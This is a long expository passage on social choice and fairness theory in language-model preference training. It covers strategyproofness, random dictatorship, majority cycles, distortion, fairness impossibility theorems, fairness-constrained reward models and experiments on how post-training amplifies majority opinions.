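Raters can also lie about what they want. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they like better by reporting a false ranking. Suppose a rule picks exactly one answer for every possible combination of strict rankings from a finite group of people, and at least three answers can win. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favourite among the answers that can win.

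The theorem applies to a model that always gives the top-scoring answer, which is what standard training produces as the penalty approaches zero. It shows that somebody could gain by lying in at least one situation, but not that lying is easy or that raters would try it. A contractor who sees a few hundred comparisons and doesn't know how others voted would struggle to work out which lie would help. An organised campaign among the users who rate a public chatbot's answers would have a better chance.

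This theorem doesn't strictly apply to maximin, which uses satisfaction as well as rankings and may mix answers, but people can manipulate maximin with the same kind of lie. If all 55 of A's supporters claimed that C would give them no satisfaction, maximin would give A 44% of the time and B and C 28% each. This would raise the liars' true satisfaction only from 0.60 to 0.61, but it would lower that of B's supporters from 0.60 to about 0.44.

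Gibbard's 1977 theorem on lotteries applies to a model that outputs probabilities. Here a rule is strategyproof if no one can raise their expected satisfaction by reporting a false ranking, whatever satisfaction values fit their true ranking. If there are at least three answers, people may hold any strict ranking, and the rule always gives the answer everyone ranks first when there is one, then the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships, which pick a person at random and give that person's top answer. Some people may have a higher chance of being picked than others, but a random dictatorship that treats people alike is the proportional lottery.

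This is a strong argument for proportion over the other ways of choosing a common policy. If a developer wants to treat people alike, respect unanimous favourites and give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, the model has to give each answer in proportion to the number of people who rank it first, unless something limits the preferences people can have.

### What random dictatorship costs

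Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that preferences are limited to weighted sums of fixed features. In their setting, majority votes on two-way choices are also strategyproof, so random dictatorship is no longer the only option and the argument for proportion is weaker.

They also show that random dictatorship doesn't require a separate model for each person. Picking one rater at random and always following them gives each person the same expected satisfaction as picking a new rater for each question. A single model that randomly varies its answers can replace this lottery over raters and match that expected satisfaction exactly, or as closely as the developer likes.

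Ordinary training on anonymous comparisons can even produce this result. Here the model faces two-way choices and picks each option with the probability that the fitted scores imply. Its effects on people's satisfaction equal those of random dictatorship if raters never contradict themselves, all raters are equally likely to label each question, and the model meets the same mix of questions in training and in use. This is consistent with the Borda result because the model uses the fitted probabilities without the sharpening that a weak penalty causes.

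Random dictatorship can produce much lower average satisfaction than the best policy when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. Suppose 95 people value answer X at 0.01 and answer Y at 0, while five others value X at 0 and Y at 1. Always giving Y would produce an average satisfaction of 0.05, but random dictatorship gives X 95% of the time and averages about 0.01. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure gains relative to choosing at random, and prove that on this measure random dictatorship can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

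Such extreme cases did not appear in the real data tested, which covered people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in all four, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger on average. When people's choices were modelled as highly consistent, satisfaction also varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under the other rules. But on the language-model data, it left some people worse off than random choice would have. The evidence supports random dictatorship as a tolerable compromise on those questions, but not as a protection for small groups with a lot to lose.

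### Majority cycles

Majority rule gives no clear verdict when majorities form a cycle. Suppose the hundred raters had these rankings instead:

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | A | C |
| 25 | C | B | A |

The 35 who rank B first now prefer the other side's case to the balanced answer. A beats C by 75 to 25, C beats B by 65 to 35, and B beats A by 60 to 40. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever answer a developer chooses, a majority would prefer another one.

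*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, when there are no ties, some set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Scores can't match a cycle, because A can't score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the answers, and any scores that decrease down the ranking match them. Any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves, so a developer only has to check groups of three.

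A cycle also removes the formal conflict between majority rule and proportion, since there is no Condorcet winner that must get all the probability. In this example, Nash learning without a penalty gives A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%, so every answer gets at least three quarters of its proportional share. The agreement is partly accidental, because the probabilities depend on the size of the majorities and not on first choices. B gets the most probability even though more people rank A first.

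Cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows. With three answers, about 6% of all possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce one. For $n$ answers and at least three raters, the paper proves that

$$P(\text{cycle})\ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The simplest version assumes that each rater independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Another version gives each answer a weight, and each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between fixed limits above zero, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

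The paper concludes that reward models will usually fail to capture human preferences. This goes further than the theorem supports. In the weighted version, the share of the whole population that prefers one answer to another is simply

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two answers' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each answer's score equal to the logarithm of its weight. If the weights differ, the population has no majority cycle at all, and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of raters about more and more answers, so that chance decides some of the close comparisons. With a fixed list of answers, enough raters would make cycles very unlikely. When all rankings are equally likely, every pair is tied in the population, and the raters' majorities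 are entirely due to chance.

The result is therefore a good reason to be cautious about small panels, but it is weak evidence of cycles in what people want. Real preferences may contain cycles for other reasons, as in the table above, but they are more structured than random rankings. For example, cycles can't occur if answers lie on a line in the way Black described.

A cycle is also harmless to majority rule if another answer beats everything in it. The paper gives an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% support, so the fourth is still the Condorcet winner. However, under the same random models, Condorcet winners become rare too. With three raters, the chance that one exists falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

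### Richer representations expose more cycles

Cycles in the data also affect how well a reward model can fit, depending on how detailed its representation of each answer is. The representation is the list of features the model uses to calculate the answer's score, so two answers with the same representation must get the same score.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of raters prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Two yes-or-no features describe the answers:

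| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

A reward model whose only input is feature 1 must give the first and third answers the same score. It therefore predicts a 50–50 split between them, although two thirds of raters prefer the third. A model that uses both features can score all three answers differently, but no set of scores can fit the raters' cyclic preferences. The differences between scores must add up to zero around the cycle, whereas the raters' percentages imply differences that add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08.

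Their June 2026 theorem separates these two kinds of error. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of raters who prefer one answer to another. Let $\tilde p$ be the average share over all the pairs that look the same to the reward model, and let $\hat p$ be the share that the model's scores predict. The model's loss above the lowest possible loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]$$

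The left term, the embedding loss, measures the information that the representation discards. The right term, the agreement cost, measures how badly the scores fit the preferences that the representation retains. If we add detail to the representation without losing any existing distinctions, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls or stays the same, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same. The same trade-off applies to DPO.

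In experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. Their sum was often lowest at a medium level of detail. Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation may not be the best.

With perfect fitting, letting a model see more detail can't raise the total loss, because the model could ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. So the theorem doesn't prove that the total has to rise. In the three-answer example, the best possible total is about 0.057 for each comparison between different answers, whether the model sees one feature or two. Adding the second feature turns all of that loss from embedding loss into agreement cost. If the total rises in an experiment, the likely cause is imperfect fitting.

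The theorem does show that a better representation won't settle a conflict between raters. A better representation can reveal that people disagree about two answers that used to look alike, but a developer who wants to follow majorities must still model the comparisons directly, as Nash learning does, or choose a rule for breaking cycles.

### Choices that don't show how much people care

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average satisfaction a developer can lose by knowing what people choose but not how much they care. It defines a rule's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction under the rule. A rule with a distortion of 5 may deliver only a fifth of the achievable satisfaction.

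They assume that each person has a satisfaction value between 0 and 1 for every answer, and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A person who values two answers at $u_1$ and $u_2$ picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(u_1-u_2)}}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how consistently people choose the answer they like better. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for this number, which has nothing to do with the penalty in preference training.) Under this assumption, choices contain some information about intensity. Someone who barely prefers an answer will often pick the other one, while someone with a lot at stake almost never will.

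That information disappears when the developer pools choices from different people. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10 and about 4.8% of people value answer D at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values D at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group nearly always chooses D, and the large group rejects it only about 52.5% of the time, so D is chosen in half of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other answers also split 50–50, because everyone is indifferent between them.

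The developer sees only ties, so has no reason to favour any answer. But average satisfaction is about 0.048 if the model always gives D and 0.0095 if it always gives one of the others. If the list is long, a rule that treats the answers alike will seldom give D, and average satisfaction will be about a fifth of what it could be. More raters wouldn't help if each made only one comparison, since the percentages are already exact.

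Gölz and colleagues prove that, for long lists and one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This limit is about 1.1 when $\kappa$ is 1, 2.5 when $\kappa$ is 5 and 5 when $\kappa$ is 10. Nash learning achieves it exactly. Standard training without a penalty does worse, with distortion that is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and at most the square of the limit.

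Standard training can do much worse if the trained model must also stay close to the reference model. In one construction, most comparisons include a popular answer that the reference model almost never gives. The fitted scores are accurate for comparisons with that answer but rank the other two answers in the wrong order. Since training can't move the model far enough to use the popular answer, it results in the worse of the other two. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially with $\kappa$. Nash learning's guarantee still holds when measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model.

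Nash learning follows majorities, but it has the best worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction. For the original hundred raters, it always gives A and averages 0.55, while the Borda winner, C, averages 0.68. Those raters also never contradict themselves, which corresponds to an infinite $\kappa$, and the guarantee then gives no bound. So the theorem gives a developer a reason to prefer Nash learning when they know nothing about how much people care, but not when they have good evidence that C is an acceptable compromise.

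Collecting more information from each rater could help. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Maximin and similar rules depend on that difference. Under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the population's mix of preferences. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also work, and the time someone takes to decide may show how strongly they feel.

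The developer must also use a rule that considers who made each comparison. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit still holds with two or more comparisons per person for a broad class of rules, including standard training and Nash learning. These rules never give more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer, even if the few people who want it care far more than everyone else. Inferring how strongly people feel from inconsistencies in their choices also assumes that everyone chooses equally carefully, because a careless rater with strong preferences would look like someone who hardly cares.

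## What the impossibility theorems for fair prediction add

The voting theorems concern what a developer should do with people's preferences once they are known. But a reward model also has to predict what people would think of answers nobody has rated, and it can be wrong more often about some groups than others. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025), an audit of eight leading reward models, found significant unfairness between groups.

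*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying school and employment tests showed in the 1960s and 1970s that several reasonable definitions of a fair prediction can't all hold at once.

### Errors about whether people will accept an answer

The simplest case is a model that predicts whether members of a group will accept an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a real one, which predicts whether a user will react to an answer with "Love". Across ten past updates of a chatbot, the predicted rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. That figure covers all users together, so it could hide errors that fall mainly on one group.

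Five terms describe such errors:

- The base rate, $p$, is the share of answers that a group accepts.
- A score is calibrated within groups if it means the same thing for each group. Of the answers that the model gives a 70% chance of acceptance, each group accepts 70%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the answers a group rejects that the model predicted it would accept.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of the answers a group accepts that the model predicted it would reject.
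- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of predicted acceptances that are right.

The last three need yes-or-no predictions, which a developer can get by setting a threshold for the score, such as 50%.

### Chouldechova's identity

The modern debate began with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally reliable for both must have different error rates for each.

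The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose a group judges $N$ answers. It accepts $pN$ of them, and the model correctly predicts $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of those acceptances. For every correct prediction of acceptance, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ answers that the group rejects gives

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

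If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. The next table shows this for two groups that each judge 1,000 answers, both with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group that accepts 50% | Group that accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 500 | 200 |
| Acceptances correctly predicted | 400 | 160 |
| Acceptances wrongly predicted | 100 | 40 |
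| Answers rejected | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Closing this gap makes another measure worse. If the developer let the pickier group's FPR rise to 0.20, its PPV would fall to 0.5, so the group would reject half of the answers the model predicted it would like. If the developer instead cut the other group's FPR to 0.05 and kept its PPV at 0.8, its FNR would rise to 0.8, and the model would fail to identify most of the answers that group likes.

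There is no conflict if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The identity also allows a model that makes no false positives but misses some acceptances, because a PPV of 1 makes the FPR zero whatever the base rate.

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If the two groups had equal PPVs and equal FNRs, then by the identity the FPR would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found a larger gap because COMPAS also had a lower FNR for Black defendants.

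### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without a threshold. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Among the answers people reject, the average score is the same for both groups.
- Among the answers people accept, the average score is the same for both groups.

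All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let $x$ be the average score of rejected answers and $y$ that of accepted answers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p$$

For the group that accepts 50% of answers, this simplifies to $x=1-y$. For the group that accepts 20%, it becomes $4x=1-y$. Both equations hold only if $x=0$ and $y=1$, so every rejected answer must score 0 and every accepted answer must score 1.

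If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and a model could meet all three conditions by giving every answer the same score. But equal base rates don't guarantee that a useful model will meet the conditions. A model with little data about one group could still be wrong about that group more often.

Demographic parity, a further criterion, requires the model to predict acceptance equally often for each group. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, a score can satisfy at most one of parity, equal error rates and calibration, unless it is perfect or carries no information about the outcome. Even a perfect score fails parity, because it reproduces the difference in base rates.

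Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can all hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In the example, if the groups accepted 50% and 45% of answers, their FPRs would be 0.20 and 0.16. If they accepted 50% and 20% but the model had a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the FPRs would be 0.05 and about 0.01. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world data sets in which many models were nearly fair by several conflicting measures. The theorems therefore matter most where groups differ widely and are hard to predict, as is likely on contested questions.

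*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers can equalise error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but the same score then leads to different decisions for different groups. The book argues that the right criterion depends on the use. False positives matter most in a decision to detain someone, while a doctor who reads a risk score needs it to be calibrated. By the same reasoning, a system that filters out answers should limit false negatives if its main risk is withholding something useful. Calibration matters more for training a policy, because the training formula uses the size of the scores.

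### What carries over to preference training

The arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no prediction with a recorded verdict to check it against, including a prediction that a rater will accept an answer.

Pooled reward models fit groups badly when the groups disagree, and they also fail the fairness criterion of calibration within groups. If two groups of equal size accept 50% and 20% of the same answers, a model that has no information about who is judging but gets the overall rate right predicts 35% on average for both. This satisfies demographic parity, but no amount of data can calibrate the model within groups. *PEBS* (2026) proposes adjusting the scores for each rater, with smaller adjustments where there is less data.

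Pairwise comparisons are different, because their base rate depends on how the developer orders the answers. If the order is random, every group prefers the first answer about half the time, so the base rates are equal and the theorems don't rule anything out. The conflict returns if the developer measures something more meaningful, such as how often each group prefers the more cautious answer.

The idea of an error applies less easily to reward models. A court can find out later whether the police arrested a defendant again. If a reward model predicts whether a particular person will accept an answer, that person's verdict shows whether the prediction was right. But if it predicts whether an answer is harmful, there may be no truth beyond what the raters think. Whether there is depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. Where raters are witnesses to a plain fact, they can be wrong,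 and a model that matched every group equally well would also copy every group's mistakes. Where they report a community's standards or exercise authority, the model can be wrong only about what they think. Coyne adds that agreement between raters, a common test of data quality, is unsuitable in those two cases because there is no reason to expect them to agree.

Calibration does not require a single correct label. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes sorting raters' labels into groups that reflect different values and training a model whose predictions are calibrated within each group. A label may belong to several groups.

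The criteria apply least well to the policy, because it writes text instead of making yes-or-no predictions, and an essay has no false positive rate. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) offers a substitute that compares long answers claim by claim and tests whether they differ more between demographic groups than within them. This can detect a difference in treatment but can't show that the difference is a mistake, since a model may be right to mention pregnancy in medical advice to some users and not others.

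### The claim that no language model can be fair

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go further than the theorems and argue that a general-purpose language model can't meet even one serious fairness criterion across all its uses. They acknowledge that they did not develop this argument mathematically, and its strength varies by criterion.

Fairness through unawareness requires that a model never receive sensitive information, such as a person's gender or national origin. A lender can delete a column from a table, but a language model learns from text full of such information. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If Portugal were removed, the story would no longer explain why the trip was easy. Models can also guess personal characteristics from what people write.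 Language models therefore can't meet this standard, but one that knew nothing about gender or nationality would be a poor assistant anyway.

Fairness to producers requires a search or recommendation system to share attention fairly among the people who supply its content. This criterion still applies when a user asks a language model for coffee shops in San Francisco. But if the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the model can use what it learned from websites without sending anyone to them, so there is no attention to share. For such answers, developers could replace the criterion with one about credit or payment.

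One objection to group fairness, which includes parity, calibration and equal error rates, is that language models serve too many populations, for too many purposes, with too many sensitive attributes. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every possible distribution of data. But a developer needs fairness only on the distributions that occur in use. A large number of groups is not a decisive obstacle either. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated for every group on a list, even if groups overlap. The groups can be topics, such as medicine, as well as kinds of people. Someone still has to name the groups and collect data on each, so the objection remains strong for uses nobody anticipated. Multicalibration also doesn't equalise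 error rates.

Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, but a measure of similarity that suits job applications won't suit medical advice. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person get the same output they would have received as a member of another group. Testers often test for this by changing only a name or a dialect in the prompt, but Anthis and colleagues argue that a realistic counterfactual would change more than the wording. These are good reasons to doubt that a single measure can suit all uses, though a developer can still defend a measure for one use.

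A fair representation keeps useful information about people but removes anything that reveals the sensitive attribute. This is difficult because the attribute can itself be useful. Gender, for example, may be irrelevant to a loan but essential to a diagnosis. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ between groups, features that hide group membership both overall and among people with the same outcome can't predict the outcome at all. Features that partially hide it can still be useful, but they lose more predictive power as the gap in base rates grows.

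A system built from fair components, such as a language model that passes instructions to an image generator, isn't necessarily fair. This is a reason to test the complete system as well as its parts.

The arguments against certifying a model as fair for every purpose are convincing. Smola and Smola prove a related result, that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another. But they count every difference as a failure, even if one group only asks about cooking more often. Their theorem shows that a checklist can't rule out differences, but it doesn't show that the remaining differences are unjust.

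Neither paper rules out fairness by a stated criterion, for stated groups and a stated use. Anthis and colleagues mostly propose alternatives of this kind. They want developers to share data on how people use their models and to involve affected people in the design. They want evaluations to address the harms of a specific use instead of relying on trick tests about pronouns. They also suggest having AI systems simulate users and grade answers, because people can't test every use by hand, but they warn that these systems have their own biases.

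### Fairness constraints on reward models

Developers can also build a criterion into training. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add penalties for differences between groups to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;L(\phi)+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ are the reward model's parameters, $L$ is the usual loss, $C$ measures how far the gaps between groups exceed a chosen tolerance, and $\lambda$ are the penalties. Each penalty rises during training while its gap exceeds the tolerance. The method, called FARO, can constrain parity, error rates, or what Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, which compares groups only among people who share an attribute the model may use, such as age.

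Parity has an unusual meaning in FARO, which always lists the rater's chosen answer first and requires the model to give that answer the same average probability in every group. This is closer to equal accuracy than to ordinary parity. Because the chosen answer always comes first, every group's base rate is 100%, so the constraint avoids the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes. The table gives results under the parity constraint for ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information. A lower bias score is better.

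| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Across all three constraints and both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.9 to +4.4 percentage points. However, the "before" columns show results for the original language models, not for reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraint.

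Choi and colleagues describe their theory as a formal account of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but they don't prove any minimum loss of accuracy. One result limits how unfair the trained policy can become:

$$\Delta(\pi)\le\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest gap between groups. At a divergence of 0.02, the policy's gap could be 20 percentage points larger than the reference model's, and from 0.5 upwards the limit says nothing, because no gap can exceed 100 points. They also prove that a Pareto frontier between accuracy and fairness exists. This would be true even if one policy were best at both, so it doesn't establish a cost.

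Another theorem states that a fairer reward model produces a policy at least as fair, apart from a small error. Choi and colleagues state explicitly in an earlier draft that this relies on "standard monotonicity assumptions". In effect, the proof assumes that smaller gaps in the reward model lead to smaller gaps in the policy, which is most of the conclusion.

The guarantee for the reward model is weaker for small groups. Ignoring a constant factor, one part of the possible error is about 0.17 for a group with 100 comparisons and 0.017 for a group with 10,000.

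A fairness constraint can't improve the best achievable fit to the training data, but it may improve accuracy on new data by preventing overfitting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites work by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) for the claim that the loss of accuracy grows with how much group membership adds to what the other features already predict. For preferences, the loss should therefore be larger on questions where groups disagree and the text of the answer doesn't show who will like it.

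### Errors about votes and rules for counting them

Arrow's theorem concerns how to combine people's views, while the prediction theorems concern mistakes in predicting those views. Such mistakes matter even if everyone agrees on how to combine them. Suppose all hundred raters in the running example agree that the majority should decide between A and C, and a reward model predicts their votes. In fact, 55 raters prefer A and 45 prefer C. If the model misclassifies 20% of A's supporters and 5% of C's, it predicts about 46 votes for A, and C wins.

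Equal error rates would have prevented this, since misreading 20% of each side leaves A with 53 votes. Errors that cancel out would also have prevented it, even at unequal rates. For example, misreading 11 people on each side means misreading 20% of one side and 24% of the other. Majority rule needs only accurate totals, which Halpern and colleagues aim for with pairwise calibration. Accurate totals are not enough for personalisation, because everyone whose preference the model misreads gets an answer they don't want.

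Better predictions reduce the conflict between fairness criteria, and perfect predictions would remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. But even perfect predictions would not reduce the conflict between voting rules. A developer who knew all hundred rankings exactly would still have to decide whether to give A every time, C every time, or a mixture.

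## How trained models measure up to each definition

The voting and prediction theorems describe ideal training. Real models stop short of the optimum, go through several stages of training and answer questions that no rater judged. Finding out whether a model follows majorities, reflects a population or treats sides evenly therefore requires testing it, and the result depends heavily on the test.

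### Comparing models with opinion surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) established the survey-based test. Its data set, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls of US adults, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A tester puts the same questions to a model and measures how far its answers are from each group's. For answers on a scale, the distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two sets of answers match, multiplied by the number of steps it would move. Suppose a question has three options, a model always picks the first, and a group splits evenly between the first and the second. Half of the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. That is a quarter of the maximum distance, 2, so the alignment is 75%.

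This tests proportion across answers, because a model gets a perfect score only if its answers vary as much as the group's do.

A model's survey answers can differ from what it writes freely, and the multiple-choice format can also hide any opinion it has. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave OpinionQA questions to three models trained only to predict text. All three chose whichever option came first at least 94.9% of the time.

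### Training on a known mix of opinions

Outsiders seldom know what mix of opinions a finished model learned from, so they can infer little from its lean about how training treats disagreement. Liu and colleagues controlled the mix by training three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) themselves. They used questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, college graduates from people with a high-school education or less, or evangelical Protestants from everyone else, and counted each group's most common answer as its opinion. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the other group supplied the rest.

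Training covered half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on the original wording of those questions and on the other half of the questions.

Write $p$ for the first group's share of the training answers, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the number of test questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the first or the second group's. The agreement score is

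$$\text{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model goes beyond the mix in the direction of the larger group:

$$\text{Amp}(p)=\begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. If the model gives the Democratic answer to 85 questions, the Republican answer to 13 and some other answer to two, its agreement score is 85/98, or 0.87, and its amplification score is 17 percentage points.

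Liu and colleagues compared five training paths. All began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the GRPO stages, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the better ones. Every stage before the last used a balanced mix.

The table averages the amplification scores over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixes between 10% and 90%. A model that always sided with the larger group would average 25 points.

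| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Imitation only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Imitation, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Imitation, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path amplified the imbalance. On the other questions, the models leaned towards the larger group, but usually by less than the mix did. Training still amplified the imbalance when Liu and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, and when they added general training data to dilute the opinions.

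### Why paths ending in DPO amplified more

Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they did not test directly, for why the path that ends with DPO followed by GRPO amplified least. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, regardless of which answer the model would generate by itself. GRPO learns only from differences among the model's own eight answers, so it learns almost nothing if all eight pick the same option. An earlier round of DPO concentrates the model's probability on one option, so the eight answers vary little and a later round of GRPO has little to learn from.

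GRPO and DPO both had training targets close to majority rule. In the GRPO stage, each use of a prompt rewarded one group's answer, picked at random according to the mix. The larger group's answer therefore earned a reward more often, so the policy with the highest average reward always gives that answer. The DPO stage used $\beta=0.1$, which in the earlier calculation turns a 60% share into 98%. GRPO probably amplified the majority less than DPO because training moved the model less of the way to its target.

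In a second version of the experiment, the models wrote out a chain of reasoning before choosing an option. They still learned to side with the larger group, but they no longer exaggerated its share. Their agreement scores stayed close to the mix, so a 70% share led to a score of about 0.7.

### A proportional model can look majoritarian

The agreement score counts only the most probable answer to each question, which makes it a misleading test of proportion. Suppose there are ten questions and two groups in a 70–30 mix. One model always gives the first group's answer to seven questions and always gives the second group's answer to the other three. It scores 0.7, which counts as no amplification, even though everyone who asks it a given question gets the same answer. Another model gives the first group's answer 70% of the time on every question. It answers in proportion but scores 1, the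 highest amplification possible.

Liu and colleagues' confidence data suggest that this matters in practice. They measured confidence from 0, where all options are equally likely, to 1, where the model is certain. After imitation training on a balanced mix, confidence was below 0.25, so the model would often have given different answers if asked repeatedly. On the path with the least amplification, confidence was above 0.85 at every mix. That path resembles the first model in the example. Some of the amplification on the imitation-only path probably comes from the scoring.

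They also repeated the analysis with full answer distributions. Amplification shrank on all five paths, most of all for imitation training, but it didn't disappear. This check has a similar weakness, because it compares the model with the groups' real survey answers, while the training data contained only each group's most common answer. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that learns from a 70–30 mix of Democratic and Republican answers, and reproduces that mix exactly, gives the first option 70% of the time. That is above the Democrats' own 55%, so the model gets the maximum Democratic score.

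The same example shows that a group's majority answer can hide a lot of disagreement. The training data would record the first option as "the Democratic opinion", although 45% of Democrats rejected it. Liu and colleagues found that the two parties' answers were similar on many of their questions. A direct test of proportion would sample the model's answer to each question many times and compare the frequencies of its answers with the mix.

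The reasoning result warrants the same caution because Liu and colleagues generated only one chain of reasoning per question, always taking the most probable next word. It is unknown how often a different chain would have led to the other group's answer.

### Removing a learned lean

A developer who finds a political lean in a model might try to correct it with balanced data. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version further on every data mix.

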